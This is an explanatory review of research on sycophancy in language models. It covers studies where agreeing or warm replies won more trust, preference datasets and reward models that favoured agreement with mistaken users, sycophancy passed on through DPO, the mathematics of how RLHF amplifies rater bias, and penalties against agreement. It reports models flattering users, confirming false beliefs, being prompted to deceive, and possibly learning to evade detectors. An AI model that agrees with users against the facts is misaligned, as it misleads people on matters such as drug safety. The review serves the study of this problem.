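|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varying tone | 804 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| Imagined quarrel, varying stated source | 801 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.61 |

Agreement raised every rating in every experiment. It also made participants about one to two points surer that they had been in the right, and less willing to make amends. In messages to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of participants who had read the disagreeing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the agreeing one. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis as a main test, but it shows that people used the advice as well as liking it.

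The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of agreement alone. According to the study's preprint, the disagreeing assistant in the live chat had instructions to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few assistants would talk like that by default, and people may have trusted it less partly because it was harsh. The study had no neutral assistant for comparison because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as support. Nobody had established who was right in the live chats, so some of the agreement may have been warranted.

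In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants rated a reply lower in quality and trusted it less, by 0.56 points for ability, when told it came from an AI instead of a person. But the reply swayed their view of the quarrel just as much, so measuring only reported trust would have made the label look protective.

Nobody can look up who was right in a quarrel, and the experiments on quarrels recorded no checking. The nearest equivalent would be asking a friend or thinking through the other person's side, which the agreeing replies were less likely to mention. For factual questions, Yazan and colleagues cite work by Elsweiler and colleagues to support the claim that people fail to check results that confirm their beliefs. Elsewhere, Yazan and colleagues describe the same work as showing that people favour such results, and say only that they might then check less. The man who believes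 ibuprofen is safe with warfarin is probably less likely to open the leaflet after an answer that agrees with him, but the direct evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that he will like the answer.

### Does warmth raise both errors and acceptance?

If the same trait makes a model wrong more often and its readers less careful, the two effects multiply. Suppose a neutral assistant gets 20 of every 100 answers wrong and people accept half of those, or 10. If warmth raised the error rate to 27% and nothing else changed, people would accept about 14 wrong answers. If warmth also raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50% to 63%, roughly what Yazan and colleagues' estimate implies, they would accept 17.

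There is good evidence that training a model to be warmer makes it err more often. Ibrahim and colleagues took real conversations, had the assistant's replies rewritten in a warmer style that aimed to keep the content, and trained five models on the result. They then compared each model with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm versions' error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average. (The paper's abstract gives 10 to 30 points, well above this average.) The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, and to 12.1 when the user also expressed an emotion.

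Several controls point to warmth as the cause of the extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model did worse on one of them. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their answers were shorter, but a gap of about seven points remained after adjusting for length. Three models trained on the same conversations in a cold, concise style did roughly as well as their originals or better. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025, preprint) also reports that instructing two of the models to be warm, without training them, had a smaller and less consistent effect, though errors still rose by up to 14 points in one of them when users stated false beliefs. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

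There is much less evidence for the rise in acceptance. It comes from one result of modest strength by Yazan and colleagues, and the checking logs don't support it. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues also made half of the replies friendly and human-like and the other half machine-like. Tone alone had no significant effect on rated quality, trust or willingness to return after correction for multiple tests. The friendlier tone did slightly change how agreement affected people's view of the assistant's morals.

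Warmth also means different things in the two lines of work. Yazan and colleagues changed the tone of answers to make them cheerful but kept the facts the same. Ibrahim and colleagues changed how the models behaved, but nobody used the answers to make decisions. To test for compounding, researchers would have to give both versions of a model to people who were free to check the answers, and count the errors those people missed.

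Warmth may still raise readers' trust indirectly, by making models agree with them more. The warm models confirmed more false beliefs, and in Cheng and colleagues' experiments agreement raised trust but tone did not. If warmth does work this way, training for it would increase both trust and errors, though whether people would then check less remains an open question.

### Which features can come without a better answer?

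A model can produce every one of these features without being more accurate. It can write "I know it's" before any answer, and add more sentences to any answer. Yazan and colleagues' warm chatbot was equally cheerful in right and wrong answers. Reasons are nearly as easy to produce, whether or not the answer is right. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that was told to argue either for or against it and was allowed to lie. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and more collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than people who heard the case against. But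 arguments against the theories produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections undid the effect of the arguments for them.

Increasing these features through training affects accuracy differently for each one. Confident wording could be informative if it tracked the model's own estimate of being right, but it stops being informative when every answer has it. Length and warmth needn't affect accuracy, although the warm models show that training on style can change substance. The accuracy of agreement depends on the user. When the user is wrong about a fact, an assistant that agrees is wrong too, so rewarding agreement then rewards error, whether or not the raters know it.

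A source that supports the answer is harder to fake than a tone of voice, but this only helps readers who open the source. Yazan and colleagues' chatbots gave working links with every answer they displayed. The linked pages made up about 1% of the ordinary web pages participants visited.

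## Do human ratings reward agreement over accuracy?

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people gave higher ratings to replies that took their side in a quarrel. Most preference-based training instead relies on raters' choices between pairs of answers. Companies and research groups have published large collections of these choices, so researchers can study them directly. In most collections, the choices slightly favour agreement with the user, but the user is often right, so much of that agreement is accurate.

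### Where the claim comes from

The best-known evidence comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive, better written or closer to the user's views. A feature scored +1 if the first answer had more of it, −1 if the second did, and 0 for a tie. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to the crowdworkers' choices:

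P(first answer preferred) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φ is a feature's score, α is the weight the regression learns for it, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If every feature is tied, the probability is 50%. The regression was Bayesian, which in this case means it started with every weight assumed to be close to zero and moved each one only as far as the data justified.

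A model based on features of the answers correctly predicted which answer people preferred in 71.3% of pairs it hadn't seen, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data. A single feature could shift the probability of an answer being chosen by up to about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, although assertiveness was a stronger one in some versions of the analysis. People also chose truthful answers more often.

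Matching the user covers much more than flattery. An answer would match if it gave a vegetarian recipe to someone who wanted one, or agreed with a user who was right. Each weight describes the effect of one feature when all the others are equal, so the regression shows that people tend to pick the answer closer to the user's view when two answers are equally truthful. When one answer matches the user better but the other is more truthful, the prediction depends on both weights, and the regression can still predict that people will prefer the more truthful answer.

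Sharma and colleagues tested that conflict with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, five crowdworkers chose between a paragraph that explained why the user was wrong and a paragraph that argued persuasively that the user was right. They were told not to check facts elsewhere. To produce the persuasive paragraphs, the researchers instructed a model to deceive and kept the best of 4,096 attempts.

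Raters usually preferred the response that corrected a misconception, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. The researchers counted a misconception as hard if Claude 2 gave it a relatively high probability of being true. The easiest group included the claim that climate change is a hoax, and the hardest included the claim that Georgia grows more peaches than any other US state.

The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 showed a similar pattern, scoring the persuasive falsehood above the explained correction 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Across all the misconceptions, it scored the falsehood above a short correction such as "I don't think that's right" 95% of the time. Some of that difference must come from the short remark being unhelpful. The persuasive paragraphs were also far more polished than most sycophantic answers, so the rates may be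 lower for ordinary answers.

### Assertive answers and missed errors

Even raters who don't favor agreement can reward inaccuracy if they miss errors in answers that sound sure. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers mark ten kinds of error in 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. Other crowdworkers rated the same texts for overall quality. Refusing the request lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors and misreadings of the source material lowered it much less.

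In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write either authoritatively or cautiously. The researchers carefully labelled a sample of the texts themselves and compared their labels with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers undercounted factual errors overall, by more when the text was authoritative and by less when it was cautious. The cautious texts contained fewer factual errors than texts written without any instruction about tone by the researchers' count, but more by the crowdworkers'. The researchers knew what they were testing when they labelled the texts, so their labels weren't fully independent.

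Cautious texts also received the lowest quality ratings, and assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68 across all the texts. This may be because raters dislike hedging, or because 24% of the cautious texts refused the request, compared with 3.5% normally, and a refusal deserves a low rating. The correlation also doesn't show whether assertiveness made texts seem better or quality made them seem more assertive.

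Rewarding assertive answers does not necessarily favour sycophancy, because a correction can be stated as confidently as a false reassurance. But it can lead to a lower rating for the correction when the correction is hedged and the false reassurance is not.

### How much of the agreement was deserved?

Sharma and colleagues' regression couldn't separate agreement with a user who was right from agreement with one who was wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues designed their study to distinguish the two. They reused HH-RLHF and added two other datasets. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public ask their own questions, compare two models' answers and vote. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries choose among four answers. Across the three datasets, they analysed 41,783 conversations in which the user had made at least one claim.

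A language model first gave each claim one of seven labels, including valid, invalid, contested, unsupported by evidence, and unverifiable because it concerned the user's own experience. It then rated the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It used the label and the rating to determine whether the answer had agreed with a claim it should have corrected or qualified.

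Three of the researchers labelled 299 answers by hand, and the grader matched their majority verdict on 92% of them. In all 24 mismatches, the grader flagged inappropriate agreement where most of the researchers did not, so it somewhat overreports sycophancy. It did about as well on another 99 answers, for which five experts had settled on the right labels. Those tests covered its yes-or-no verdict, and its seven-step scale is less dependable. When three different models graded the same pairs of answers, any two of them agreed on which answer was more agreeable, or that the two were tied, only 54% to 61% of the time. By all three models' grades, preferred answers were still more agreeable on average in every dataset.

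The margin for each dataset in the table is the percentage of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
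| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters favoured agreement with valid claims in all three datasets, as they should. Chatbot Arena's voters also favoured agreement with invalid claims about morals and relationships, by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly against it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the instructions and setting matter here. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, so an honest answer to an invalid claim would contradict the person voting.

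The average in Community Alignment is low, but the results vary somewhat. Among its American annotators, the margin for invalid factual claims was +10.1 points, although this figure is based on only about 125 choices.

The yes-or-no verdicts are more direct evidence of whether ratings favour agreement over accuracy. Readers can calculate from the published percentages how often people chose the faulty answer when only one of the two had the fault.

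| Dataset | Chose the answer that wrongly agreed | Chose the answer that wrongly challenged the user |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 41% |
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 26% |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 39% |

Raters who reliably valued accuracy would rarely choose an answer that agreed with a mistaken user or challenged a correct one. Here, at least half the time, they chose the answer that wrongly agreed, so even the ratings in Community Alignment, which showed almost no preference for agreement, did little to reward correcting mistaken users. Raters were less likely to choose an answer that challenged a user who was right, so an assistant that couldn't tell whether a user was right would get better ratings by agreeing. Grading mistakes probably pull all these figures towards 50%, so the true preferences may be stronger than they look. The two answers in a pair also differed in other ways.

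### Does the newer study refute the older one?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue, and their results support, that the story in which people generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter is too simple. Both they and Sharma and colleagues found that answers closer to the user's view won more often in HH-RLHF, so the newer results don't overturn the earlier measurements. They narrow the claim by showing that the size of the preference depends on who is rating and what the user has said, and that much of the preference is for warranted agreement.

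Sharma and colleagues held other qualities of the answers equal but didn't consider whether the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did consider this, but because they didn't control for other qualities, some agreeable answers may have won because they were clearer or more complete. An analysis that did both could show whether raters prefer agreement with a mistaken user for its own sake.

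If most users in a dataset are right, raters will mostly have good reason to prefer answers that agree with the user. A reward model that is poor at telling true claims from false ones may then learn to reward agreement itself, even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a model on the human choices. How much training would enlarge a small preference for agreement is a separate question.

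### Did the raters check?

These datasets record which answer people chose but not whether they looked anything up first, so attributing the margins to a lack of checking is an inference.

A lack of checking is an unlikely cause of some of the margins. The largest margin in the table is for moral and interpersonal claims, which people can seldom settle by consulting a source. One of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' examples in this category is a tenant who wants to ruin a negligent landlord's ratings by posting from several accounts. If he votes for the answer that encourages him, it is probably because he is angry, and spending more time searching online might not change his vote.

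For factual claims, a lack of checking is more plausible. Hosking and colleagues included some texts that a model had written for a completely different request. Crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though the mismatch doesn't affect whether a text is true. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression and then judge the details to fit it. Crowdworkers also agreed with one another less about factual errors, which take work to find, than about refusals, which are easy to see (0.64 versus 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement).

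Sharma and colleagues' misconception test shows how people rate answers they can't check, but it had no comparison group that could check them. Raters preferred corrections less strongly when the misconceptions were hard, as one would expect if they were relying on what they already knew. But hard misconceptions also tend to sound more reasonable, and the researchers warn that a few of the statements on their list may be true.

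Of these studies, Hosking and colleagues' comes closest to varying how carefully people judge, because it compares crowdworkers with the researchers themselves. But the two groups differed in expertise, motivation and probably time, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered. To isolate the effect of checking, researchers would have to give the same pairs of answers to similar raters, some with time and sources and some without. None of these studies did this.

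### Agreement that needs no biased rater

Some sycophancy arises after training is over. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 finished models 3,298 messages, each containing a doubtful claim in the voice of an invented person. Putting a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven percentage points, while a different person's profile made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. When a long conversation separated the profile from the message, the average increase fell to between 2.4 and 3.5 points.

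The invented people expressed their views more plainly than real users do, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary use. Each model was the same with and without the profile, so ratings can't explain the difference the profile made. But training on ratings may have helped make the models responsive to profiles.

AI judges can also reward agreement by following their grading criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 admirable-sounding values that seemed likely to cause trouble, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a model write criteria for each. Their request didn't mention sycophancy, but the criteria for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

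The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, some with criteria that emphasised a value and others with criteria that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time and the second group 36.9%. The first group's rate was higher for all 20 values. Training with a neutral judge gave a rate of 37.9%, so emphasising the values added only about two points, even though the researchers had chosen them to show the effect. When they picked 20 values at random, emphasising the value gave a higher rate than emphasising its opposite for some values and a lower rate for others.

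In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in data that no human had rated. They studied OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. One stage of its training applied Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) to pairs of better and worse answers. For about half the pairs, the developers simply treated an answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as better than one from its small relative, Qwen3-0.6B.

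To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked factual questions that the model answered correctly, then objected with remarks such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time afterwards.

The explanation lies in how DPO works. It treats an answer *y* as having the implied reward

*r*(*y*) = β ln(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*))

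where π₀(*y*) is the probability that the model would write the answer before training, π(*y*) is the probability afterwards, and β is a constant. If one model writes all the winning answers and another writes all the losing ones, the reward that best explains the results is

ln(*p*₁(*y*) / *p*₂(*y*))

with *p*₁ and *p*₂ as the two models' probabilities of writing the answer. Training on this reward moves the student towards whatever the first model does more often than the second. Qwen3-32B gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and the student picked up that difference from pairs about other things.

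The other results fit this explanation. Training on only the Qwen pairs produced a model that gave in 35% of the time. Swapping the labels, so that the small model's answer was always the preferred one, lowered the rate to 0.6%. Across 15 students trained on different pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates of giving in accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' own rates.

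The pairs did not appear to reward flattery. About 6% of the winning answers agreed with the user's stance, as did about 6% of the losing ones. When only one answer endorsed a false premise, that answer won 10.6% of the time. Although the measures differ, these labels seem to have penalized false agreement much more than the human choices did, and the model still became more sycophantic. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs didn't help. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that selected subsets of Tulu 2.5, a general preference dataset, can also make different models more sycophantic, though an algorithm picked those pairs for this purpose.

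The same thing could happen with human raters who don't prefer agreement. Larger models tend to write better answers, but in Blank and colleagues' tests they also often gave in more. Raters who chose the better answers might therefore select the more sycophantic models without meaning to. The effect isn't inevitable, since sycophancy fell slightly after DPO in another open model, Tülu 3, for which an AI judge chose between answers from many different models. The mechanism explains how sycophancy passes from one model to another, but not how the first model acquired it.

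In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. They found that most of the sycophancy appeared before preference training, when the models learned from sample answers. Preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues' result for OLMo 3 7B looks very different from Blank and colleagues'. When users disputed a correct answer, the model switched to a wrong one 60.5% of the time before preference training and only slightly more often, 63.8%, afterward. The tests probably explain much of the difference. Yang and colleagues used a series of increasingly elaborate rebuttals, which changed most of the model's answers even before preference training, while Blank and colleagues used one-line objections, which the model had mostly resisted before that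 training.

Yang and colleagues' findings are also weaker evidence about human raters than their title suggests. According to Blank and colleagues, the preference pairs for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 came mainly from AI judges or from a rule that preferred the larger model's answer. Claude 2 offers better evidence because its reward model learned partly from human choices. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2, too, was sycophantic before reinforcement learning. They argue that a reward that strongly penalized sycophancy should have trained it out, and that this didn't happen.

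## How does training amplify a bias in ratings?

If raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, training on their choices under strong optimisation pressure can produce an assistant that agrees habitually, more than 55% of the time. Shapira and colleagues worked out the mathematics of this in a paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Their main results are theorems about an idealised form of RLHF, and most of the reasoning needs only school algebra.

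### From choices to scores

The usual way to turn raters' choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score *r* and assumes that only the difference between two scores matters:

P(*a* beats *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. If *w* is the share of raters who choose *a*, rearranging gives

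*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*) = ln(*w* / (1 − *w*))

The right-hand side is the logarithm of the odds that *a* wins, or the log-odds. A 55% win rate means a score difference of 0.20, 70% means 0.85 and 95% means 2.94. Small changes in the win rate have large effects near the extremes, so going from 95% to 99% adds as much to the difference as going from 50% to 84%.

This model does not account for differences between raters. Halpern, Micha and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that it treats conflicting choices as noise around one shared judgment, even when people really disagree. With unlimited data, the fitted scores rank answers by how often each beats a randomly drawn alternative, which is a voting rule called the Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves a similar result for hidden context, its term for anything that affects people's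 choices but is missing from the data. Whether a rater checked is usually hidden context, so the choice of someone who looked up ibuprofen and warfarin looks the same in the data as the choice of someone who guessed.

### From scores to a new assistant

The next step adjusts the probability that the assistant gives each possible answer. In the idealised version, training maximises

average reward − (1/β) × distance from the starting model

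The distance is a standard measure of how much the probabilities have changed, called the KL divergence. The number β stands for the optimisation pressure, because a larger β makes it cheaper to move away from the starting model. (The formula for Direct Preference Optimization uses the same letter for the inverse of this quantity.) The best solution is

π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × exp(β*r*(*y*)) / *Z*

where π₀(*y*) is the starting probability of answer *y*, π(*y*) is its probability after training, and *Z* is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each answer's probability by a weight that grows exponentially with its score. At β = 4, an answer that scores one point above another gains on it by a factor of about 55.

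If there are only two possible answers, one agreeing and one correcting, the two steps combine into a single rule:

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (*w* / (1 − *w*))^β

Suppose the assistant initially gives each answer half the time. At β = 1, training makes it agree exactly as often as raters prefer agreement. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) identifies this special case. At β = 4, if raters prefer agreement 55% of the time, the assistant agrees 69% of the time. If developers drop the distance term, the assistant always gives the top-scoring answer, even if its score is only slightly higher. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls this preference collapse.

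### When does agreement become more common?

A real assistant could answer the man with the sore back in countless ways. Some of these answers agree that ibuprofen is safe for him, and the rest correct him. Let *p* be the share that agree before training. Let *M*₁ be the average weight exp(β*r*) among the agreeing answers, and *M*₀ the average weight among the corrections. After training, the agreeing share is

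*pM*₁ / (*pM*₁ + (1 − *p*)*M*₀)

and subtracting *p* gives the change:

*p*(1 − *p*)(*M*₁ − *M*₀) / (*pM*₁ + (1 − *p*)*M*₀)

Everything here except *M*₁ − *M*₀ is positive, so agreement becomes more common exactly when the agreeing answers have the larger average weight.

Shapira and colleagues derive this from a more general theorem about any measurable feature of an answer, such as its length or how confident it sounds. Training changes the feature's average by its covariance with exp(β*r*) in the starting model's answers, divided by *Z*. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so training increases any feature that tends to accompany a high score, whether or not a rater cared about it.

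Because of the factor *p*(1 − *p*), training barely changes an assistant that is already sure of its answer. If agreeing answers carried nine times the weight of corrections, an assistant that agreed half the time would end up agreeing 90% of the time, while one that agreed once in a thousand times would stay below 1%. But if agreeing answers carried a thousand times the weight, even the second assistant would end up agreeing about half the time. The same factor slows improvement, because an assistant that nearly always endorses some mistake will keep endorsing it unless training pushes strongly against it.

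This inertia also has a practical cause. Many training algorithms sample a handful of answers to each prompt and reinforce the better ones. If an assistant agrees once in a thousand times and the algorithm samples four answers per prompt, 99.6% of the groups contain no agreeing answer to reinforce. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) notes that groups whose answers all score about the same contribute little to training. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) seems to describe a case of this, in which Qwen3-8B firmly disagreed with users at the start and shifted only slowly even though the reward favoured sycophancy. The evidence is thin, consisting of three sampled answers and a training loss that would begin near zero for any model.

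When β is small, exp(β*r*) is close to 1 + β*r*, and the change simplifies to roughly

β × *p*(1 − *p*) × reward gap

Under weak optimisation, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers get a higher average reward than corrections, and falls if they get a lower one. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, this reward gap equals the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. A bias in the ratings therefore becomes a reward gap of the same size, and training acts on that gap.

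### Rare answers with extreme scores

When training pressure (β) is strong, the kind of answer with the higher average score can become less common, because exponential weights favour the highest-scoring answers of each kind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99 of every hundred corrections score 0 and one, which is exceptionally clear and kind, scores 3. Corrections then average 0.03, which leaves a reward gap of 0.97 in favour of agreement. If 20% of answers agree at the start, training at β = 1 raises that share to 36%, as expected from the gap. Training at β = 4 cuts it to less than 1%, because the exceptional correction then has about 3,000 times the weight of an agreeing answer, which more than makes up for its rarity.

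Rare bad answers can mislead in the other direction. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth recommends something reckless and wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall. Their average score is still slightly below that of the corrections, because a 1% win rate counts heavily in log-odds. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreeing answers can have the lower average score even when they win nearly every comparison. Very light training would make agreement a little rarer in this example. At β = 4, however, the share of agreeing answers rises from 20% to 53%, because training nearly eliminates the reckless ones and makes the rest more common.

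### How much checking would be enough?

Shapira and colleagues start from the raters' preferences and don't model checking, which takes one more step to add. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a question has one agreeing answer, which is wrong, and one correcting answer. Each rater checks with probability *v*. Raters who check choose the correction 95% of the time, and raters who don't check choose the agreeing answer 70% of the time. The agreeing answer then wins with probability

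*w* = 0.05*v* + 0.7(1 − *v*)

This exceeds one half when *v* is below about 0.31. The table shows how training at β = 4 changes an assistant that initially agrees 20% of the time.

| Raters who check | Agreeing answer wins | Reward gap | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 18% | −1.52 | 0.06% |
| 50% | 37.5% | −0.51 | 3% |
| 30% | 50.5% | +0.02 | 21% |
| 20% | 57% | +0.28 | 44% |
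| 10% | 63.5% | +0.55 | 70% |
| 0% | 70% | +0.85 | 88% |

The trained assistant hardly changes when checking falls from 80% to 50%, but agreement rises from 21% to 70% when checking falls from 30% to 10%. A developer watching the assistant's answers might therefore see little sign that raters had become careless until checking was close to the threshold.

The threshold depends on what people do when they don't check. If they chose the agreeing answer 55% of the time instead of 70%, checking would have to fall below 10% before training increased agreement. If they chose it less than half the time, because a warning sounded more expert, training would reduce sycophancy even if nobody checked. Low checking therefore increases sycophancy only if people favour agreement when they don't check. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that how much real raters favour agreement varies with the topic and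 with whether the user's claim is valid. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, interprets Shapira and colleagues' work as showing that whether RLHF increases or reduces sycophancy depends on bias in the comparisons, not that RLHF always amplifies it.

Majority voting among raters can enlarge the effect. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers reduce several raters' choices to a majority verdict before fitting the scores. With three independent raters per pair and 10% of them checking, the agreeing answer would win about 70% of the verdicts, compared with 63.5% of individual choices, and training would leave agreement at 88% instead of 70%. When most raters check, majority voting strengthens the correction in the same way.

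### What the formulas assume

The theorems assume that the reward model has unlimited ratings and can give each answer whatever score fits them best, and that the training algorithm finds the exact optimum. A real reward model is trained on few comparisons and must generalise to new prompts, new answers and people who never rated anything.

The Bradley-Terry model may also fit people's choices badly. It requires the log-odds margin of *a* over *c* to equal the sum of the margins of *a* over *b* and *b* over *c*, and people's choices needn't obey this rule. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the raters' average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, while the best-fitting scores favour correction by 0.07. They also prove that a large enough bias always produces a reward gap in its own direction, with a threshold that depends on the model's average error in predicting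 the choices.

Another simplification is that training happens once, whereas developers sometimes train in rounds, each starting from the latest version of the assistant. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in theory, *k* rounds with the same reward are equivalent to one round at *k* times the pressure. With 30% of raters checking in the example above, one round leaves agreement at 21%, but ten would bring it to 36%. In that paper's experiments, the equivalence held for the reward model's score but not for the true reward, which was significantly higher after repeated rounds than after a single round at higher pressure. The formula may therefore predict the rise in the measured score better than it predicts the quality of the answers.

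### Tests with real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour agreement with mistaken users. They took factual questions and added a user's opinion. In some prompts, the user suggested an answer and admitted to being unsure. In others, the user objected to the assistant's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers, then scored them all with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

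The reward gap was positive on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user objected to an earlier answer. The share was similar for three reward models with very different designs and sizes, from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. These models gave corrections higher average scores on most prompts, which is less alarming than the paper's title suggests. But a reward that favours the mistake on a third of such questions is still poor.

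The exact share is uncertain, because the two sets of answers may have differed in more than agreement. Shapira and colleagues got agreeing answers by telling the model to justify the user's view and never admit that it might be wrong, and got corrections by telling it to put accuracy first and recheck carefully. They acknowledge that the reward models may have responded partly to an encouraging or assertive style, and they didn't control for length. At least one prompt, which asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue, also has no false belief to correct.

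They then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap, had a different model write *N* answers to each prompt, and kept the one with the highest score. As *N* grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative gap. The gap had been measured on another model's answers, so the prediction held across models.

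This procedure, called best-of-*N* selection, tests the direction of the effect better than its size. It depends only on how answers rank, whereas the training formula depends on how far apart their scores are. Suppose 20% of a model's answers agree with the user, and all of them score slightly higher than every answer that corrects the user. The best of 16 answers will agree with the user 97% of the time, although training at β = 4 would hardly change the model.

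Shapira and colleagues compared a publicly available model with a version that had gone through RLHF, and found the second more sycophantic. They didn't train either model themselves, so the comparison doesn't show that the measured gap caused the increase. Sycophancy could rise overall even if the reward favoured corrections on most prompts, because the overall change depends on how much the assistant's behaviour shifts on each prompt, as well as on how many prompts it shifts each way. Prompts on which the assistant is already sure contribute almost nothing.

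### A penalty for agreement

The same algebra shows how to stop training from increasing sycophancy. Subtract a fixed amount λ from the score of every agreeing answer when the user is wrong. This multiplies *M*₁ by exp(−βλ). Agreement stays at its starting share if the two average weights are then equal:

exp(−βλ) × *M*₁ = *M*₀

Solving for λ gives

λ = (1/β) ln(*M*₁ / *M*₀)

If *M*₁ is no larger than *M*₀, no penalty is needed and λ is zero. In the worked example with 10% of raters checking, λ equals the reward gap of 0.55, and the penalty keeps agreement at 20% and prevents it from rising to 70%.

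Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty is the smallest sufficient correction. Of all the ways of answering that keep agreement from rising, the one it produces is closest to what training would have produced without it. Training still makes better answers more likely relative to worse ones, both among answers that agree with the user and among answers that correct the user. But the penalty only prevents an increase in agreement, so an assistant that was already sycophantic before this stage would stay that way.

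To apply the penalty, developers need a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build because an answer can endorse a belief by leaving something out. They also need to identify the prompts where the user is wrong, since the penalty is meant only for those, or training will penalize agreement with users who are right. Shapira and colleagues warn that the assistant may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. They leave training a model with their penalty to future work.

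The nearest test is an older one by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a small classifier to recognise sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity, then subtracted its output from the reward. They asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. The feedback followed the user's opinion more closely when they selected the best of up to 32 answers by the original reward, and less closely when they selected by the penalised reward. A poem has no correct verdict, so they did not have to work out when the user was wrong. They also did not retrain the language model, so it had no chance to learn to evade the classifier.

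In a small experiment described in the Stanford course report *Do Persona Vectors Track Sycophancy Under RL Fine-Tuning?*, Carneiro trained a model on questions where the user stated a wrong answer, and penalized replies that another language model judged too deferential. The judge's scores for deference fell modestly, but a measure of sycophancy based on the model's internal activity rose for the same replies. When Carneiro added that measure to the penalty, the measure dropped sharply and the judge's scores barely moved. The effects were small and came from one model on one task, and they don't show whether the judge or the internal measure was right.

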